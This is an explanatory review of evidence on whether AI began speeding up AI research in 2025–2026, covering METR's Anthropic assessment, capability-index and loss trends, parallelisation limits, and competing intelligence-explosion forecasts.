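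The research gained from more capable AI depends heavily on how well small experiments predict the behaviour of large models. If a test with a thousandth of the compute is informative enough, researchers can run a thousand tests with the compute they would have used for one. But a fixed thousandfold gain would only raise the limit that compute places on research. To remove that limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Most of the NanoGPT speedrun's gains held on moderately larger models, which is some evidence that small tests can be informative. However, the transformer's advantage grew with scale, which suggests that small tests can badly understate the most valuable ideas.

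AI could also get more from each experiment by choosing better ones, a skill that researchers call taste. *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI systems with human experts on this skill and estimated that AI's taste doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A forecasting model by the AI Futures Project had used about 8 points in one set of assumptions. With 4.6 instead, better taste alone causes runaway growth in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. This result also depends on assumptions about parts of research taste that the test didn't measure.

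Both human reviewers in the shadow evaluations criticised the agents' choice of data and experiments, which seems to conflict with *TasteVal*'s estimate. But the estimate concerns how fast taste improves, and a skill can improve quickly while still being poor. The rate of improvement also matters more for an explosion than the current level. The shadow evaluations also tested whether an agent would abandon a failing project, and an AI could choose well between experiments without being able to do that.

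### Dividing research among many AIs

An explosion driven by the number of AI researchers also requires them to work in parallel. The exponent λ in the growth equation accounts for some duplicated work, but it doesn't limit how much they can get done as their number grows. With a λ of 0.5, a million times as many researchers get a thousand times as much done, and a trillion times as many get a million times as much done.

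Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this can't hold for arbitrarily large numbers. In his example, no number of today's engineers with today's tools could double the productivity of a factory that makes robots in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

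AI research has similar constraints. Many steps in a training run depend on the result of the previous step, so more chips allow more runs at once but don't necessarily make each run shorter. If answering a question takes five week-long training runs, each depending on the one before, the answer takes five weeks no matter how many researchers there are. A million AI researchers would also need a million useful tasks and some way to learn from one another's results.

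Trammell therefore adds parallelisation technology to the growth model. This means anything that helps divide research, coordinate it and put the results back together, such as Anthropic's software for running teams of agents. Research can go only as fast as the scarcer of two things allows: the supply of researchers and the ability to use them all at once. He distinguishes three cases in which r is above 1:

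- If parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research labour grows, the explosion happens as in the standard model.
- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than AI technology as a whole, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

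If r is below 1, the model gives no explosion in any case. A high r is therefore still necessary but no longer enough.

AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies can start with everything the others know, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large but one-time gain from this. Copies also share the same biases, which he calls a severe limitation today, though he expects developers to eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones. He still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion, but he has no estimate of how fast parallelisation technology improves and says that researchers have barely studied the question.

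Groups of agents, often called swarms, provide some early evidence about λ. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026) reports an analysis by Ord in which a swarm of four agents needed about twice as many total tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. Because the four work at the same time, they could in theory finish in half the time. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents generally has about the same effect as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which puts λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. He had hoped for a lower number, since a higher λ makes an intelligence explosion more likely.

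Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is more sceptical. He accepts that swarms of agents solve many problems faster, but argues that they do much less to help AI solve harder problems. In the experiments he reviews, the gains on harder problems often shrink very quickly as agents are added, and may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents get much better at dividing up work. He also says there are fewer experiments than he would like.

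Ord and Naam could both be right, because they measure different things. Ord compares a swarm with a single agent that has more tokens. If five times as many tokens let that agent solve only slightly harder problems, the swarm would also solve only slightly harder problems. Speed alone may be enough for an intelligence explosion at first, since AI research includes much work that today's models can already do. But if the next advance needs an idea that none of the copies can come up with, more copies may not find it.

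OpenAI's proof of the Navier–Stokes result is the best-known success of a large swarm. If Ord's estimate held for groups that large, the 10,000 agents would have done about as well as a single agent using between 80 and 625 times as many tokens as each of them used. That would waste most of the swarm's tokens, but a single agent might have needed months or years to do what the swarm did in 88 hours. Nobody has reported running a smaller group for longer on the same problem, so we can't tell how much the size of the swarm contributed.

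Trammell proposes an experiment to find how many AI agents can work on a task before extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same task, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for the same length of time. They could also test whether better coordination tools raise that number.

### The length of each round

In the standard model, AI progress feeds back into research continuously. In practice, improvements arrive in rounds, because someone has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next. Ord's paper for Forethought shows that accounting for this generation time changes which kinds of intelligence explosion are possible.

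Suppose each round adds the square of the current capability. Starting from 1, capability rises to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If a round takes six months, those five rounds take two and a half years. A continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity in six months, by which time capability in the version with rounds has only doubled.

A fixed generation time rules out a mathematical singularity, in which capability becomes infinite by a certain date, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if generations get shorter but never fall below some minimum length. Growth can still be faster than exponential, as in this example, where capability first doubles, then triples, then rises sevenfold.

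For progress to become infinite in a finite time, the rounds of improvement have to shrink towards zero fast enough that their total length stays finite. Ord gives an example based on a 1985 paper by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. AI systems that do research take two years to double the speed of computers. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this continues, the total never exceeds four years, however many rounds there are. If the rounds instead took 2 years, 1 year, 8 months and 6 months, following the pattern 2/n, they would still shrink towards zero, but their total length would grow without limit and there would be no singularity.

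A falling doubling time is not enough, because it can fall while the generation time stays the same. If one six-month round doubles capability and a later round of the same length multiplies it by 16, the doubling time drops from six months to about six weeks.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An agent can rewrite its own instructions and tools in seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains would probably run out quickly if nothing else improved. Better pretraining takes months, and a new method of making chips can take decades. AI could shorten all of these times, but he expects each to have a minimum.

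He thinks an explosion could plausibly go through several phases. Capability would first grow exponentially, at a pace set by human researchers. As AI took over more of the work, the rounds would get shorter and the growth rate would climb. Once the rounds couldn't get any shorter, growth would be exponential again but much faster, until capability approached an upper limit and leveled off. This sequence assumes each round multiplies capability by about the same factor, which may not hold if ideas get harder to find.

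Progress can still be fast when there is a minimum generation time. If each generation raises capability by 50%, capability grows by 50% a year when generations take a year, and about 130-fold a year when they take a month.

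## Whether AI progress sped up in 2025 and 2026

If AI is speeding up research more than bottlenecks are slowing it down, AI progress should be accelerating. Four measurements from late 2026 all show faster progress than before, but the speed-up ranges from about 1.2-fold to sevenfold. The measurements are an outside assessment of Anthropic, the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizons, and OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text.

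### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed of the four. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic with a team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

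The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the statistical uncertainty in one version of the analysis. Other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR has two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, which would suggest that 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would suggest that 1.4 is too low. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by a true figure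 of 1.3 or 3.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of it, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI's contribution would be about 1.2. METR thinks other factors probably also contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, so most of its effect probably came from helping researchers.

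Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could speed up other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence supports a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full report might not settle the question.

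Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In August 2026, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR used one of the private indicators to calculate that progress had accelerated 1.97-fold.

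The number 2 matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic meets it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said on 10 November that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates.

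### A jump or a steeper slope

A higher average pace can come from a single jump. Suppose a company's scores rise by 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds another 7 points. Over the year that includes the jump, the scores rise 22 points, an apparent speed-up of 47%. Over three years, they rise 52 points instead of 45, an apparent speed-up of only 16%.

The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models kept climbing quickly after the jump that came with Claude Mythos, the company's largest family of models. This makes it hard to maintain that the jump was the only change in the rate of progress, though Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone allow that reading. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

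A mixture of the two also fits the data. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph without Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, matched the data quite well. This is still a substantial acceleration, but less than METR's central estimate. Because there are so few models after the jump, small changes in which ones are included can change the slope a lot.

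### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The public index shows an earlier speed-up, in 2024, when developers began releasing models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI tested whether four measures of capability had accelerated at about that time, and three had. A single straight line was the best fit for the fourth, which is based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2. This benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers had not concentrated their reinforcement learning on such tasks, which may be why progress on them did not speed up.

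There are signs of a second speed-up in 2026. Epoch AI scores OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) at 147.1 and GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) at 158.6, a rise of about 13 points a year. In November, Epoch AI reported in its newsletter that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174. The best score had therefore risen about 15 points in eight months, or 23 points a year. The March score alone is uncertain by two or three points in either direction, so the true rate could be several points a year higher or lower.

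In a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may have sped up because it got the same gain OpenAI had got a year earlier, rather than because AI was doing research. Nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI, and that Anthropic's scores bent upwards only in late 2025. Each company's pace roughly doubled once, and its scores then rose along a roughly straight line. OpenAI's doubling came too early for coding agents to explain it, and most people attribute it to reinforcement learning on reasoning.

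This is a serious alternative, and it is compatible with METR's view that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025. OpenAI's scores since then fit it less well. Both o3 and GPT-5.4 Pro are OpenAI models, so the rise of 13 points a year is also OpenAI's pace after its first speed-up. Epoch AI found in mid-November that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2, which implies that OpenAI improved by about 22 points a year after March. OpenAI therefore seems to have sped up again after it had already had its gain from reinforcement learning. But this conclusion depends on three scores, and OpenAI may have had another reason to speed up in 2026.

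### Time horizons

Kinniment and colleagues report that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are mostly software tasks, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that rate, horizons become ten times as long each year, compared with about seven times at the 131-day doubling time that Tadepalli used for the period since 2023. Measured by doublings per year, progress has sped up by about a fifth.

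Estimates of the strongest models' time horizons depend on long tasks, and timing people on those tasks is expensive. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated how long the rest would take. Even with the additional tasks, the upper bound on Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate.

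Errors of this kind affect the horizons more than their rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. The drop in doubling time from 131 days to about 110 is somewhat larger.

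The analysis could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people. If it did, they would have finished faster than ordinary experts, making the tasks look shorter than they are. Newer models would then get too little credit for solving them, and horizons would be doubling faster than METR estimates.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss figures, which companies usually keep secret. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, the measure of prediction error used in the model-collapse experiments, so lower is better. Pachocki wanted companies to use it as a shared safety measure. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his admission that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

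The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At these rates, loss fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to November, compared with about 0.07 in the more than three years before. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity went from falling 2% a year to falling 14% a year.

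A sevenfold change is more surprising on this scale than on most others, because standard scaling laws predict a slowdown when compute grows at a steady rate. As loss approaches the lowest level any model can reach, each further reduction needs a larger multiple of compute.

OpenAI's earlier difficulties may explain much of the change. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, OpenAI applied ordinary human research all at once, with far more compute than in its previous pretraining runs. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, which supports this account because loss can't improve much while a company keeps reusing the same pretrained model.

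If gw is right, the slow period before February was as abnormal as the fast one after it. Loss fell by about 0.05 a year on average over the whole record. The recent rate of 0.156 a year is about three times that average, compared with about seven times the rate in the slow period. The backlog of delayed improvements should also run out. If loss keeps falling at the recent rate through 2027, a two-year backlog will no longer be enough to explain it.

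Loss curves from other companies would help, since those companies had different difficulties at different times. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, gives Anthropic's curve, which also falls over time. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, regards loss as an excellent research tool but warns that it leaves out reinforcement learning entirely.

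That omission can hide a lot of progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI found that scores have risen by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 22-point difference amounts to more than a year and a half of progress.

Something similar may explain why loss broke its trend so sharply in 2026 when capability indexes did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a research note in which METR suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Suppose a model's capability depends both on how well it predicts each token and on how much it gains from writing thousands of tokens before answering. OpenAI could have mainly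 improved the gains from longer output between 2024 and 2025, and mainly improved prediction in 2026. Loss would then stay flat and drop suddenly, while capability rose fairly steadily. METR presents this explanation as a hypothesis, in a format that gets less review than its usual reports.

### How the choice of unit changes the answer

The four measurements use different units, and they also compare different periods:

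| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the index | About 15 points a year | About 29 points a year | 1.9 |
| Best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 13 points a year | 23 points a year | 1.8 |
| METR's time horizon | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 110 days | 1.2 |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | Fall of 0.022 a year | Fall of 0.156 a year | 7.1 |

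A 1.9-fold speed-up on one scale can be a very different number on another. As with chess ratings, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed amount, so a steady rise on the index is exponential growth in those odds. If 10 points tripled the odds, for example, a 1.9-fold speed-up from 15 to 29 points a year would raise the yearly multiplier on the odds from about 5 to about 24.

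A steady rise on the index means exponential growth in the odds, so an upward bend means the odds are growing faster than exponentially. METR's finding is therefore stronger evidence of acceleration than an upward bend in the raw odds would be, because the raw odds would curve upwards even if the index rose by a steady 15 points a year.

But the spacing of the points is an estimate. If the index places the hardest benchmarks further apart than it should, a model that solves them will gain too many points, and steady progress will look like acceleration. Time horizons use a more natural unit, hours of human work, but they have a related problem. A constant doubling time means steady progress only if going from two days to four is about as hard as going from one hour to two. Longer tasks may mostly need the skills of shorter ones plus the ability to stay on course. If so, later doublings will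 be easier, and horizons will grow faster even if research does not speed up.

The right unit depends on the purpose. To predict when AI will be able to do a certain job, the hours it can work unaided may be more useful than points on an index. Estimating r, the returns to research, requires a measure of efficiency. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic, which come closest to such a measure, but Anthropic redacted them.

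### Naam's estimate of the feedback loop

Ramez Naam doubts that AI helps research enough to sustain an intelligence explosion. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), he estimates that the feedback loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very quickly by the standards of other technologies and says he could be wrong.

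Suppose a discovery raises AI capability by 10 points, and the better AI helps researchers find another 5 points that they would otherwise have missed. This feedback loop has a strength of 0.5. Those 5 points lead to another 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20. At a strength of 1, every improvement leads to another of the same size, and progress sustains itself. Naam's estimate corresponds to a strength between 0.1 and 0.2, at which the original 10 points grow to between 11.1 and 12.5 and then stop.

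The strength of the loop is the product of several effects. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: how much research labour a more capable AI adds, how much that labour raises total research effort when compute is limited, and how much capability the extra effort produces. If a 1% increase in the input to each stage raises its output by 0.5%, 0.6% and 0.5% respectively, the overall strength is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. This is well inside Naam's range, although none of the stages is especially weak.

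Naam's arguments bear on all three stages. He thinks benchmarks overstate how much AI can do in real research, which would make the first stage weak. He also argues that huge numbers, of agents for example, bring sharply diminishing returns, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources because ideas get harder to find. In his view, better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing.

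The November data weaken this case. One of Naam's reasons was that there were no signs of acceleration, and METR found a large one at Anthropic. Its figures also allow a rough estimate of the loop's strength. If the loop has settled into a steady state, then

pace = outside push + strength × pace

so the strength equals the share of current progress that comes from AI's help. With METR's central figures, that share is 0.72 out of 1.9, or 0.38. An overall pace of 1.3 would make it 0.18, and a pace of 3 would make it 0.53. The loop would then need to be about 2 to 5 times stronger to sustain itself, rather than 5 to 10 times.

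The estimate of 0.38 is too high if AI's help came mainly from a one-time improvement in tools, because the next improvement will then add less than the average one did. It is too low if much of the benefit of recent models hasn't reached the next generation yet. The share also can't exceed 1, so in its early stages, a loop already strong enough to run away would look too weak to do so. The most important input, the 80% figure, is METR's guess.

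Davidson thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate increase in capability led to a large increase in useful research labour. The second stage also looks somewhat stronger. Progress sped up when research labour grew faster, even though the growth of compute didn't speed up. That shouldn't have happened if labour and compute could hardly replace each other, as the strictest bottleneck views hold. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, which Davidson considers the most plausible version of the objection.

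For the third stage, he thinks some of the speed-up came from AI progress becoming easier, as when reinforcement learning began to work well. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the recent acceleration should therefore give this stage more weight, because something in the loop must have been stronger than expected. This argument holds if the acceleration was real and did not come from extra inputs, but it is much weaker if one company was catching up with methods another already used.

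### More inputs, better tools or compounding

AI progress can speed up because of more compute and staff, a one-time gain from new tools or methods, or compounding, in which each generation of AI adds more to research than the last. Any of the three could double the pace of progress in the first year, but the pace after that would depend on the cause.

If more compute and staff caused the speedup, progress should slow when those inputs stop growing faster. METR is confident that training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration, which is strong evidence that the largest of these inputs wasn't responsible there. According to gw, compute played a large role at OpenAI.

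The clearest evidence would be a table of every model's pretraining loss and pretraining compute. If two models trained a year apart used the same compute and the later one has a lower loss, better methods or data must account for the difference. If the later one used twenty times as much compute, most of its improvement could have come from the extra compute. Kaplan and Pachocki have published the losses for such a table, but not the compute. A similar table for reinforcement learning would need the compute for that stage and a measure of the resulting capability. Companies would also have to report how much compute they used for experiments, since they can run many more experiments without making their training runs larger.

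At least in the Jones model, a one-time gain in research productivity should speed up progress only temporarily. Suppose research effort, adjusted for duplication, grows by about 65% a year, and a new tool suddenly doubles what researchers get done. The rate of progress doubles at once, but researchers then use up the easier discoveries sooner, and the rate falls back toward what the growth in effort can sustain. It would be about 1.4 times the old rate after one year, 1.2 times after two and 1.1 times after three. In the long run, researchers are further ahead than they would have been without the tool, but they progress at the old rate.

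Reinforcement learning could produce a one-time gain for another reason. A company that raises it from 1% to 50% of its training compute has increased it fiftyfold, and can't do so again without many more chips. This fits nostalgebraist's observation of a single speed-up at each company, though such a gain should also fade as the increase ends.

Trials could directly measure how much AI tools contribute, but they have become hard to run. METR's first trial, with data from February to June 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower. METR began a larger trial in August 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that the larger trial's results are unreliable, mainly because more and more developers refused to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI.

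The developers who refuse to take part are probably those who benefit most from AI. Suppose AI makes five developers 2 times as fast and another five 1.1 times as fast, for an average of 1.55. If four of the first five refuse, the average among the remaining six is 1.25. METR also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part. And it couldn't reliably measure time for developers who run several agents at once.

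A trial of one generation of AI tools, however well run, couldn't distinguish a one-time gain from compounding, so researchers would need to compare several generations. They could give matched teams the same compute and the same open problem, such as speeding up a small training run, and have each team use a different generation of AI or none at all. If teams with the newest models find improvements three times as fast as teams without AI, and teams with the previous generation only twice as fast, AI's contribution is growing. Researchers would then have to repeat the experiment from a more advanced starting point, where improvements are harder to find, to see whether the growing help offsets the growing difficulty.

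Companies already have weaker versions of these data. They know how long comparable improvements took to find in 2024, 2025 and 2026, how many people and chips each one required, and which models those people used. If inputs grow at a steady rate, progress that stays at twice its old pace through 2027 would count against a one-time gain, and progress that speeds up to three or four times its old pace would be strong evidence of compounding.

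Weak compounding would take much longer to detect. With a λ of 0.5 and an r of 1.25, each doubling of efficiency on fixed chips raises the pace by only 7%. METR's estimates for one company in one year range from 1.1 to 2.9, so increases of 7% would be undetectable until efficiency had doubled several times.

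## What this means for forecasts of an intelligence explosion

Forecasters have used much the same evidence on AI progress to give dates from 2027 to 2040. They disagree partly because they interpret the evidence differently and partly because they are forecasting different events. Some forecast when AI will be able to do AI research without people, and others when it will be able to do every job.

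### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, maintains a mathematical model of when AI will automate its own development. The model estimates how much effective compute a developer needs to build an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group first based that estimate on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead added a method they prefer, based on how much AI speeds up programmers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They subtract 1 from the speed-up, work out how quickly the remainder doubles, and extend the trend. For example, if AI made programmers 1.5 times as fast in January and 2 times as fast in July, the method would predict 3 times by the next January and 5 times by the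 July after that.

The group's November forecast concerns a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. A company that had one would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress in the group, gave even odds of reaching this milestone before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now all think it will probably be reached in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a lot. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

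METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. From METR's estimate that progress had roughly doubled in pace, and its guess that AI caused about 80% of the increase, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Their August model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings. They therefore tried several other ways of dating the superhuman AI researcher:

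| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that company staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has taken over | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

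The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on the same company's recent data. The result also depends heavily on METR's estimate of the overall speed-up, and METR would not be surprised if the true value were 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be a factor of 1.24 instead of 1.7. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so 1.24 would give little reason to bring forecasts forward.

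Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objects to predicting an explosion from how many research tasks AI has taken over. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Narayanan points out that at many software companies AI now writes nearly all the code, yet they release software only moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects people to keep doing the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. His objection is a good reason to distrust the third row of the table, but it matters less for forecasts based on METR's main result, because METR measured how fast the models improved.

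The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved a lot in 2026. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. They now think AI's contribution to the pace of research is five months ahead of the scenario. These comparisons use different measures, so they don't contradict each other, but a forecast that can move this far in three months could also move back.

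In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the group moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

### Davidson and Houlden on what follows automation

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) model what happens once AI can do all AI research, without predicting when that will be. Their model needs three inputs: how much faster software progress becomes at first, the returns to research (r), and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They estimate a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in less than one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years would. A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which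 came from both growing compute and better software, whereas the explosion in their model comes from software alone.

Any estimate of the distance to the limits is especially speculative. Davidson based his on asking various people how far efficiency could rise above the human brain's. When a reader questioned the estimate, he agreed that the real uncertainty was much larger than the simulations assumed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

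These probabilities are conditional on AI research already being automated, so they can't be compared directly with the AI Futures Project's. Someone who gave full automation in 2027 a 50% chance and accepted the 60% figure would put the chance of both happening at about 30%. This calculation uses the same 60% no matter when automation happens, although very early automation might be a sign of a strong feedback loop.

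### Patel's revision

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI as good as the best human AI researchers is a couple of years away, possibly only months. He expects AI to match or surpass the best experts in every field by 2030, and considers 2027 plausible. In his reply to critics, Patel predicts that automated research will make as much progress in one year as was made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

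His main reason is how quickly AI improved at mathematics. In 2024, models could barely solve high-school competition problems, and two years later they were proving results that leading mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians mainly want to understand their subject, whereas an AI company benefits from anything that makes training more efficient, even if nobody learns anything from it. Persistently trying combinations of known ideas should therefore be more valuable in AI research than in mathematics. Patel's example is the transformer. Researchers knew about attention before 2017, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues that someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

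That example was picked with hindsight. Most combinations of known ideas don't work, and people forget those. Testing an idea also costs far more in AI research than in mathematics, because it may take a large training run.

### Erdil's case for a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the estimate of r for chess programs, discussed his forecast with Kokotajlo in November 2026. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), their main disagreement is over how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

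Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to give a high probability to an explosion in which AI improves itself using a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Better AI would have to keep using these resources much more efficiently, through many orders of magnitude, until perhaps ten years of progress took six months. Kokotajlo thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. He expects progress to speed up a lot after that, and weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly.

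Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. This needn't conflict with his 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, because the two are different events. If full automation closely followed an explosion, he would be giving it about a 20% chance before 2029 and another 30% between then and 2040. He still expects rapid progress by 2027, including robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed and AI that can beat any video game sold on the online store Steam.

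A single observation could move Erdil from 20% to 50%. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4 and a 50% chance is even odds, so the observation would only need to be four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if one isn't.

### The links behind each forecast

| Forecast | Number | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher (Lifland and colleagues) | Probably in 2027 | Findings keep adding up, successors inherit them, and AI masters the rest of research |
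| AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks (Lifland and colleagues) | 35–65% before 2028 | Probably all four links |
| Over three years of progress in less than one, after automation (Davidson and Houlden) | About 60% | Findings add up and returns stay high enough |
| AI as good as the best experts in every field (Patel) | By 2030 | All four links, with better learning methods carrying gains to other fields |
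| Explosion that produces AI more competent than any expert (Erdil) | About 20% before 2029 | All four links |
| Full automation (Erdil) | Median 2040 | No explosion, if progress continues for long enough |

Lifland and colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 even if progress continues at its recent pace without accelerating further. AI could therefore take over AI research in 2027 without setting off an intelligence explosion.

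### If all four links hold

If every link holds, AI takes over more of the research, improvements of similar size arrive sooner, and the gains spread to fields that developers never trained the AI for. Progress eventually slows as software approaches its limits.

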